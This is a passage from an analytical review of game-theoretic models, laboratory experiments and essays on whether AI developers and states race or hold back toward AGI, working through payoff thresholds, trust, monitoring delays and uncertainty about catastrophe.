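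If *g* is the gain from speed, a country that holds back is better off by *c* − *g* if its rival also holds back, and worse off by *g* if it doesn't. So it should hold back if it thinks its rival's chance of doing the same is above *g*/*c*. This threshold is 53% when *c* = 30 and 10% when *c* = 160. Greater shared danger (a larger *c*) therefore makes restraint easier to keep up, but it never removes the racing equilibrium, because once the rival has accelerated, a country loses *c* whatever it does.

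That last result comes from assuming that a second accelerating country adds no danger to what the first has caused, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. If the second country instead added another 20 to the shared cost, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 40 − *c* by joining in and 44 − *c* by holding back. With *c* = 30, holding back would be better whatever the rival did, so neither country would accelerate. With *c* = 10, each country would want to accelerate only if the other didn't, which is the game of chicken. So the danger a second country adds can matter as much as the danger from the first.

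*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, begins with a harsher game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Adding risks such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation to the game could still create the conditions for cooperation.

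### How likely a disaster has to be

RAND's *c* combines the probability of a disaster with its severity. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted to the online forum LessWrong in August 2026, separates them. Each side chooses whether to build superintelligence. If the winner of a race controls its AI, it uses the AI to take *W* from the loser. With probability *p*, the winner loses control and both sides suffer doom, a loss of size *D*. If both build, each is equally likely to win. If neither builds, both get 0.

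A side that builds alone can therefore expect (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. Its rival can expect −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. If both build, the equal chances of gaining and losing *W* cancel out, and each can expect −*pD*. Mutual restraint is stable if building alone is worth less than 0:

(1 − *p*)*W* < *pD*, which rearranges to *p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1%. With *W* = 10 and *D* = 90, one side's payoffs on either side of the 10% threshold are:

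| What the two sides do | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds alone | 5 | −10 |
| This side holds back alone | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |

At a 5% probability of doom (*p*), the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, neither side wants to be the only one building, so an agreement not to build would be stable. But mutual racing is also stable. A side whose rival is building gets −*pD* if it builds and −*pD* − (1 − *p*)*W* if it doesn't, so building is better by (1 − *p*)*W*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 100%.

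The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and the threat of retaliation deters it from using them. On the view Ash was attacking, building a superintelligence is the same act as firing it, so a side that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that only a probability of doom well above 50% would stop the race. The formula shows that this threshold is too high if doom is worse than winning is good. Ash's point about retaliation still holds, though, because it explains why a side that expects its rival to build should build too.

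The threshold also makes an agreement look easier to reach than it would be. Just above it, a side gains almost nothing by holding back alongside its rival and loses a great deal by holding back alone. By the same reasoning as before, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*). When doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that means complete certainty at *p* = 10%, about 81% at *p* = 12%, and 44% at *p* = 20%. The essay cites Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk as having put the probability of doom at 10% or more, and infers that cooperation with China should be possible by the company leaders' own estimates. A stable agreement would exist at those estimates, but a leader who puts the probability at 10% and thinks doom nine times as bad as winning is good would need to be certain that the rival would hold back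 too.

The ratio of *D* to *W* is a judgement about values, so no experiment can settle it. A reader commented that the prize could be as large as the loss, since an ageing leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. The author replied that government leaders don't take this into account, though the heads of AI companies "very well might". That exception matters because the companies are the ones building the AI. If *W* equals *D*, the threshold rises to 50%.

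### When one side is ahead

The rivals are equal in the essay's main model, but Roussel and colleagues let one, the Frontrunner, lead the other, the Laggard. Each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so its safety level *s* is 0.85. A state that pauses gives up speed but causes no catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* now runs from 0 (coming second is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all). If there is a catastrophe, both states lose *C*.

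If both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>), where Δ is its lead and σ is the amount of uncertainty. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by *e<sup>B</sup>*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. With σ = 0.1, *B* is 1.5, so racing while an equal rival pauses multiplies a state's odds by about 4.5 and raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

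Whether a state should pause depends on two thresholds. Let *L* be its chance of losing if both states make the same choice. If its rival pauses, it should pause when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*<sup>−*B*</sup>)*L* / (1 − *s*) − 1.

If its rival races, it should pause when

*C* ≥ *sW*(*e<sup>B</sup>* − 1)*L* / (1 − *s*) − 1.

Each state has its own *L* and so its own pair of thresholds. Together they produce four possible situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

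- Preemption: the only stable outcome is that both race.
- Trust: both pausing and both racing are stable.
- Safe Harmony: the only stable outcome is that both pause.
- Subversion: the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races.

For equal rivals, *L* is one half. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the first threshold is 0.777 × 0.5/0.15 − 1, or about 1.6, and the second is 0.85 × 3.48 × 0.5/0.15 − 1, or about 8.9. So racing is the only equilibrium when *C* is below 1.6, and both states pause when it is above 8.9. Between those values, either outcome is stable. Total defeat counts as 0 and a safe win as 1, so a *C* of 1.6 means that the drop from defeat to catastrophe is 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat.

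Changing *W* or σ moves both thresholds:

| *W* | σ | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A smaller *W* makes coming second less bad, so a state has less reason to take risks to avoid it. With a larger σ, luck has more influence on who wins, so racing helps less. If a state races while an equal rival pauses, its chance of winning now rises only to 68%.

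A lead can cause the two states to make different choices. Suppose the Frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before. When *C* is below about 1.4, both race. When *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the Frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely, while the Laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. When *C* is above 3.6, both pause.

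At these values of *W* and σ, Roussel and colleagues' formulas make racing the only stable outcome up to a *C* of 1.6 for equal rivals, but up to 3.1 when one side is a 79% favourite. This doesn't quite fit their statement that the temptation to sprint is greatest when the states are neck and neck. With a lead of that size, the Laggard has more to gain from a sprint than an equal would, and the Frontrunner isn't far enough ahead to hold back while the Laggard sprints. A modest lead may therefore be more dangerous than either parity or a long lead, and may not give the leader room to be careful.

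### Whether the prize is worth winning

These models take the value of winning as given, but several writers argue that racing itself reduces that value. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument two assumptions that the case for racing depends on: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They conclude that, if both hold, racing would be extremely dangerous even for the likely winner.

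One danger is war. If superintelligence could cancel out nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. Keeping the research secret would stop the rival from catching up by stealing it, but would also give the rival more reason to attack. Another danger is loss of control. A system able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces would be just as threatening to its makers if they lost control of it. To gain such a lead, it would also have to improve very quickly, which would leave less time to work out how to control it. Finally, whoever controlled the system would have as great an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory would probably undermine the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

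They conclude that the race is a stag hunt, and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in nine (about 11%). They therefore claim that a treaty could work even if inspection were far from perfect. The principle is sound, but the threshold depends on the payoffs, which they chose as an illustration. With RAND's payoffs and *c* = 30, the threshold was 53%.

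*Against racing to AGI* moves from one game to the other in stages, changing one payoff at a time:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding deterrence and cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

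Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters. They lower the payoff for mutual racing because faster progress gives safety researchers less time with each generation of AI, and because making AI do what its owners intend would still leave other dangers, such as the owners misusing it or a frightened rival starting a war. They lower the payoff for racing alone because the leader may need to be far ahead, perhaps by fifteen levels of capability rather than one, and rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it gets that far.

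In the third row, racing is still at least as good as holding back whatever the rival does, and better if the rival races. So the conclusion depends on the last step, which assumes that states can deter each other or cooperate effectively. This makes the argument look weaker than it is, because a state that races alone can also lose control of its AI, yet the second stage leaves its payoff at 4. If that stage took a point off there too, racing alone would be worth 2 in the third row, below the 3 for mutual restraint, and the game would already be a stag hunt.

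Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, put the objection more simply in a 2023 *Time* article, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. In an ordinary arms race one of the parties could win, but here the winner may be the AI. Grace compared this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone else might sprint less carefully. Whether sprinting makes sense depends on how much safer it is to go slowly, how much each extra runner weakens the ice, and how bad it is to arrive second. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the researchers and investors involved may care a great deal, so their answer may differ from everyone else's.

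Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that people may race even when the incentives don't reward it. For example, cities might compete to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. So even if companies or states are racing, they may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. They may have misjudged the payoffs, in which case better information could change what they do.

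### Leaders who fear defeat more than ruin

The arguments that a race defeats itself depend on leaders fearing a shared catastrophe more than a rival's victory. Some leaders may instead risk a catastrophe to avoid losing, as the wartime commanders described earlier would. In a similar example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance that building superintelligence would lead to a loss of control that threatens human survival, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States rates Chinese domination as no better than extinction, it will build superintelligence. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when scientists wondered whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and thought that living under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind.

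How much this reply matters depends on the model. In the LessWrong essay, the badness of defeat affects how much a side needs to trust its rival, but not the threshold, because a side can't be defeated if both hold back or if it builds alone. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and has a 20% probability. A side that rates defeat as only as bad as winning is good should hold back if it is more than 44% confident that its rival will too. If it rates defeat as being as bad as doom, it needs to be more than 80% confident. Leaders who dread defeat could still keep an agreement, but they would want much better evidence that the other side was keeping it.

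In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the fear of defeat can rule out restraint. A leader who rates total defeat as no better than catastrophe has a *C* of 0 when *W* is 1, and two equal states with such leaders will race. In RAND's model, a lower payoff for coming second increases *A* − *B* and so makes acceleration more attractive. The difference arises because somebody always wins in these two models, so each side risks losing even if both hold back, and racing can reduce that risk.

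*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a still bleaker case, in which the parties choose when to deploy AGI and the first to deploy takes nearly all the market. With probability π the system is aligned and brings its owner *V*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which everyone loses *D*. If π is 0.8, *V* is 100, *D* is 500 and the investment costs 10, deploying first is worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, while letting the rival deploy the same system first is worth −100. The expected loss from catastrophe is 100 either way, so it cancels, and a rational party deploys even though it expects a net loss. The "suicide region" in the paper's subtitle refers to this situation. But the catastrophe term cancels only for a party that expects its rival to deploy. If both waited and could trust each other to keep waiting, each would get 0, which is better than −30.

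Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think no real rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to do the same. Models in which both sides choose once, at the same time, leave out this effect because neither side can react to the other.

### If holding back means that nobody builds

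RAND's model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI. Two countries that "cooperate" by keeping to the baseline pace develop AGI more slowly and safely, but they still compete to be first. The model therefore cannot support the claim that somebody is certain to build AGI, because it assumes this.

Roussel and colleagues set out to study a moratorium on superintelligence, but in their model a state that pauses can still win. If two equal states both pause, each wins half the time and neither ever causes a catastrophe. Their σ measures uncertainty about which state will win, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Only the LessWrong model includes the outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence.

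Including it in the other two models changes their results. If holding back means stopping, then in the case of equal states with *W* = 1, a state that races alone is certain to win and can expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*. We assume that a world without superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each state, halfway between victory and defeat, which is also what two pausing states could expect before. Mutual restraint is then stable if racing alone yields no more than 0.5, which requires a *C* of at least about 2.3 instead of 1.6. The same change to the RAND example, with the present state of affairs worth 60 to each country, raises the threshold for *c* from 16 to 40, because a country that accelerates alone is now sure to get the 100.

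The other threshold, above which both states pause, disappears. In the original model, a state facing a racing rival had some reason to pause, because it still had an 18% chance of winning safely and so preventing a catastrophe. If pausing means stopping, it has no such chance, so racing is the better reply to a racing rival however high *C* is, and Safe Harmony is impossible for equal rivals. For a real moratorium, these models therefore reduce to a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, as in the LessWrong essay. Fear of catastrophe can make an agreement worth keeping, but each side still needs reason to believe that the other is keeping it.

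Restraint also depends on how much leaders value the world as it is. If they put it at 0.7 on the same scale, restraint is stable once *C* reaches 1. If they put it at 0.3, perhaps because they are losing ground to a rival or expect superintelligence to cure diseases that nothing else will, *C* has to reach about 3.7. A government content with its present position therefore has more reason to hold back than a discontented one, even if they agree about the danger.

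## Models with many competitors, repeated choices and imperfect information

In the simplest models, two parties each choose once. Real races have more developers, who can change course and often don't know how far their rivals have got. More competitors usually make a race more dangerous. Repeated choices make restraint easier, unless the race is likely to end before anyone can retaliate. Better information can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

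### How careful each team is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Many later models build on it. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is small, capability matters little, and a team can overtake a more capable one by dropping precautions.

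A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

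*s* = μ/(*en*), and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the probability rises to 80%. A team gains the same amount from cutting precautions however many rivals it has, but with more rivals it wins less often, so it has less to lose by being careless.

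Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

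The race is more dangerous when teams know more, because some of them learn that they need to take risks. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams drop more precautions. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader drops precautions if the second team is close behind. In both cases, dropping precautions increases the danger, but the most capable team still wins.

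Lower enmity always reduces the danger or leaves it at zero. Having fewer teams usually reduces it too, but with *e* = 0.5, μ = 6 and each team knowing only its own capability, the probability of disaster is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

In the model, every team races and chooses only how carefully to do so. Even a team that chooses complete safety is still trying to build the AI, and one team always builds it first. A disaster probability of 80% therefore applies if five hostile teams race, and is not evidence that they will.

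### When carelessness spreads

The teams in that model also choose only once. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019) object that the model leaves out how teams adapt to one another over time. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, they propose using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy whoever is doing well.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers, who meet in pairs and race through a number of rounds. Each round brings in some income, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips them and moves at a higher speed *v*, but with probability *d* it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings. A third type starts out safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

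If the prize is close, it matters far more than the income along the way. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones share it *v* times sooner, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *d*. So both do better by being safe when *v*(1 − *d*) is below 1, which means that

*d* > 1 − 1/*v*.

However, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, it does better by being safe only when

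*d* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

With *v* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway. With five developers in each race instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

The copying strategy does not change these thresholds, because a short race leaves little time to retaliate. It does better when the prize is far away and most of the money comes from each round's income. With an income of 4 to share in each round, precautions costing 1 and nobody checking for unsafe work, developers who copy their rivals outdo unsafe ones when *d* is above 25%. But developers as a group would earn more if all were unsafe whenever *d* is below 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage more risk-taking when *d*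 is between those figures.

The effect of sanctions depends on the same thresholds. In a short race with *v* = 1.5, if *d* is 60%, unsafe developers earn on average 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 times what safe ones would, so a rule that makes everyone safe raises earnings by two thirds. If *d* is 20%, they earn 1.2 times as much, and the same rule lowers earnings by a sixth. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that sanctioning unsafe work unconditionally can reduce welfare in a short race for this reason. Han and colleagues favour penalties that grow with the severity of the violation. They also cite a policy of rewarding good behaviour until it is common and only then punishing those who still misbehave.

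These warnings about over-regulation have a narrow basis. Welfare in the model means the developers' average earnings, so harm to anyone else doesn't count. A developer can't lose more in a disaster than it has earned, which makes a disaster hardly worse than losing the race. With *v* = 1.5, unsafe development is the better choice in the model even at a 30% chance of disaster. That might be reasonable if the disaster is a failed product, but not if it could kill people who have no share in the prize. Developers who feared for their lives would also be less willing to develop unsafely than the simulated ones.

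### Retaliation before the race ends

In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, the two countries choose again each round whether to accelerate, until AGI arrives. It arrives in any given round with probability *h*, and one of them gets it. If it doesn't arrive, both collect an interim return from the AI they have so far, and play continues. They can agree to keep to the baseline pace, with the threat that if either accelerates, both will accelerate permanently.

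In the earlier example, the gain from speed was 16 and the shared cost of acceleration was 10, so two countries that chose only once would both accelerate. Leave the interim returns out for a moment. A country that keeps the agreement can expect 60. A country that breaks it can expect

60 − 10 + 16*h*.

The country that cheats bears the full loss of 10, because both countries will be accelerating whenever AGI comes. But its extra speed helps only if AGI comes in the round in which it cheats, before the other country has reacted. It therefore gains from cheating only if *h* is above 10/16, or 62.5%. Below that, the threat of retaliation makes restraint stable in a game that would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma.

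The threat is weaker than in an ordinary repeated game because AGI may arrive before the next round. A country that cheats would then escape punishment, having already improved its chance of owning AGI. As *h* approaches 1, the threat deters less and less, and the game approaches the one with a single choice.

A "round" is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. Suppose the shared cost is only 4, so that cheating is worthwhile when *h* is above 25%. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, a country that can respond within a year deters its rival, but one that needs two years does not, because the chance of AGI arriving in that time is 36%. If the yearly chance rises to 50%, the country has to respond within about five months. Inspectors would therefore have to work faster as AGI came closer. Abraham and colleagues keep *h* constant, though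 they acknowledge that it may change as technology advances. If both countries could foresee the year in which the agreement would collapse, a threat to end it that year would no longer deter cheating the year before. The same reasoning could then apply to each earlier year, so the agreement might fail from the start.

The interim returns can either strengthen the agreement or undermine it. Let *C* be each country's return per round if both hold back, *D* its return if both accelerate, and *F* its return if it accelerates alone. With *g* as the gain from speed and *c* as the shared cost, the agreement is stable when

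*c* + (*C* − *D*)(1 − *h*)/*h* > *gh* + (*F* − *D*)(1 − *h*).

If AGI is far off, *h* is small and the term containing *C* − *D* outweighs the rest. Restraint then lasts if it gives higher payoffs before AGI arrives than mutual acceleration. It may not, since faster development can also bring better products sooner. With *g* = 16, *c* = 10, *C* = 2, *D* = 3 and *F* = 4, the agreement is stable only if *h* is between about 12% and 54%. Below 12%, the extra income from racing adds up over so many rounds that it outweighs the danger at the end.

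In Root's model of the United States and China, the rivalry gets worse if the two countries play the game repeatedly, if AGI breakthroughs produce powerful new weapons, or if a pre-emptive strike is possible. A successful first strike resembles the arrival of AGI in the other RAND model, because it can prevent the rival from retaliating.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment, rather than in fixed rounds. They can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger begins only when the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, and it can grow as the gap widens. Both companies race if the danger is low and advance only as fast as safety research if it is high, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome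 is an equilibrium.

In the models with a single choice, racing was usually the best reply to a rival that raced, however great the danger. With repeated choices, a high enough danger rules out a permanent race. If one company pauses, its rival is left in the lead and then has a reason to slow down too, because the danger now depends on the rival's actions.

The companies care only about their profits, so they will accept a good deal of danger. Suppose that racing makes both companies' profits grow by 10% a year, and that safety research advances at half the companies' top speed. They then prefer pacing to racing only if racing past the safety threshold carries a yearly risk of disaster above about 5%. At 4%, both would rather race, even if the disaster would kill everyone, because they count only the profits they would lose. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that took other people's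 losses into account would find pacing easier. Pacing still lets AI advance as fast as safety research allows, so it is not a moratorium.

### What rivals can see

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a company that keeps its best AI inside its own laboratory can build a large lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's companies, unlike Armstrong's teams, can react to one another's conduct, and a company's capability shows whether it has been racing.

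An agreement therefore needs inspectors who report whether a rival is keeping its promise. But they may also reveal how strong the rival is, and a government that learns it is barely ahead may hurry. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety. Abraham and colleagues cite it among work on how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation.

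Trust matters as well as information. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies developing an increasingly profitable technology that could destroy them both. Either company can stop permanently. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, they never go beyond a definite point. Competition moves that point. In one of the paper's numerical examples, with time measured in years, the companies would stop after about 1.0 years if their market shares did not depend on who was ahead, but could go on for up to 3.5 years if being ahead gained them market share.

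The limit can disappear if companies are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. When one company stops, the other keeps advancing until it notices. If that takes long enough, neither wants to stop first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. In the paper's main example, racing brings disaster after about a year on average, but never stopping is an equilibrium only if noticing would take more than 15 years on average.

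Distrust does more damage. In the same example, suppose each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and fears that an irrational rival will never stop. If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 years on average to arrive, two rational companies can still agree to stop on the same day. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster, because each would rather wait and check that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about 0.6 years, stopping first becomes worthwhile. So a modest improvement in monitoring could make an agreement harder to keep, while a large one could make it easier.

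These results depend on the danger ending when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains once the technology exists. A company then gains nothing by stopping unless further development would increase the danger. A higher constant danger even prolongs the race, because a company that may soon be destroyed anyway has less to protect.

### From conditions to real developers

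These models all show what rational rivals would do under stated conditions, but they cannot show that real companies or governments meet them. For instance, if the gain from speed is 16, the shared cost is 10 and there are no interim returns, an agreement is stable if AGI has a 20% chance of arriving before a country can respond, but not if the chance is 70%. Nobody has measured that chance. Enmity is even harder to measure, because it depends on what a few leaders think of one another, and a new leader may think differently.

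Like RAND's one-shot game, most of these models assume that somebody builds the dangerous technology. *Racing to Ruin* is an exception, in which two companies that care only about profit both stop for good under some conditions. It is therefore logically possible for competition between self-interested rivals to end before any of them builds superhuman AI.

It is much less clear whether real companies would behave the same way. They would need to have similar views of the danger and see one another stop. Companies in the model also can't start again once they stop, whereas a real company could halt a training run and resume it a month later. Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit no longer applies if stopping is reversible. A threat to resume could then prolong a race beyond the limit or persuade both companies to stop well short of it.

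## Experiments, war games and surveys on holding back

The game models imply that rivals can hold back if they fear a shared disaster enough and trust each other enough. Experimenters have tested whether people do so when their own money is at stake. Laboratory experiments can't reproduce a threat to a country's survival, but they can change one condition at a time to see whether people still hold back. War games give players more realistic roles but allow far less control over conditions. Surveys record what people think and want, which may differ from what they or their governments would do.

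### Paying to avert a shared loss

Researchers still use a game about dangerous climate change that Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps the money they have left. If it falls short, they all lose that money with probability *p*, which they know from the start.

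A fair share is €20. If everyone pays it, each player keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each can expect 40(1 − *p*) euros, which is less than €20 when *p* is above 50%. The game is then a six-player stag hunt, in which everyone does better if all pay, but anyone who expects the others to pay nothing should also pay nothing, because one player can't fill the fund alone.

Milinski and colleagues ran ten groups at each of three levels of risk, and more groups reached the target when the risk was higher: five at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%. Failing at 10% was sensible, because players who kept their money could expect to end up with €36, instead of the €20 left after paying a fair share. But half the groups also failed at 90%, even though players would have kept €20 if everyone had paid a fair share and could expect only €4 if nobody paid.

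*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that players did better when they could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. Committed free riders ignored the messages, but players who were willing to cooperate became less likely to give up when the group fell behind.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

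In Milinski's game, everyone knows how much restraint is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) removed that knowledge in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to twenty chips, the first ten costing €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group's total fell below a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a group total and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding.

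Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number afterwards. In half the groups, the size of the loss was also uncertain, between €10 and €20.

| What the students did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average proposal for the group | Average group contribution |
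|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 149 | 156 |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 166 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 80 |

The payoffs explain the collapse. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 chips and nine of the ten students contribute 15 each. The tenth can reach the threshold by spending €6, which returns €0.75 and prevents a €15 loss. If the threshold is unknown, each additional €1 chip above a total of 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer gets back €0.20, including €0.15 from the lower risk. The ten students together get back €2, so they would all gain if everyone bought more chips, but nobody gains by buying one alone. Not knowing the threshold therefore turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Not knowing the size of the loss doesn't do this, because spending €6 is worthwhile even to prevent a €10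 loss.

Students also kept their promises less often when the threshold was unknown. With a known threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that failed, a single student had broken a pledge. With an unknown threshold, about four in five contributed less than they had pledged. Four groups contributed enough to have a 7% to 20% chance of escaping, but none escaped.

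If the uncertain range is *w* chips wide, an extra chip returns 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which covers the €1 price only when *w* is below about 16. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction that groups succeed when the uncertainty is small and fail when it is large, and their results strongly supported it. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate more when they know a threshold exists, even if they don't know exactly where, than when there isn't one.

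Superhuman AI looks much more like the unknown threshold than the known one. Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it, so a developer can always argue that one more improvement will probably be safe. If the experiment is a guide, agreeing that a catastrophe would be terrible won't be enough to stop anyone. Governments could agree on a limit that everyone can see, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training. But they would have to punish anyone who exceeded it, whereas in the game the loss came automatically if the group fell short. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend something similar for climate treaties, which could make staying out costly through measures such as trade restrictions.

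The players risk a few euros rather than national survival, but other differences between the game and an AI race matter more. No player gains by being first to cause the disaster, so restraint may be harder in a real race. On the other hand, the students could not enforce their promises, while governments can inspect and penalise one another. The game also lets a generous player make up for a selfish one, but if a single developer builds superhuman AI, extra restraint by the others cannot compensate.

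### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added a prize for coming first. They paired people recruited online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. Each player ran a company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved the company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

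Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a winner who had been unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that each player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. With strong selection, their evolutionary model predicts a switch from mostly unsafe play at 60% to mostly safe play at 90%. The model fits the participants' behavior only if it assumes a lot of randomness in their choices.

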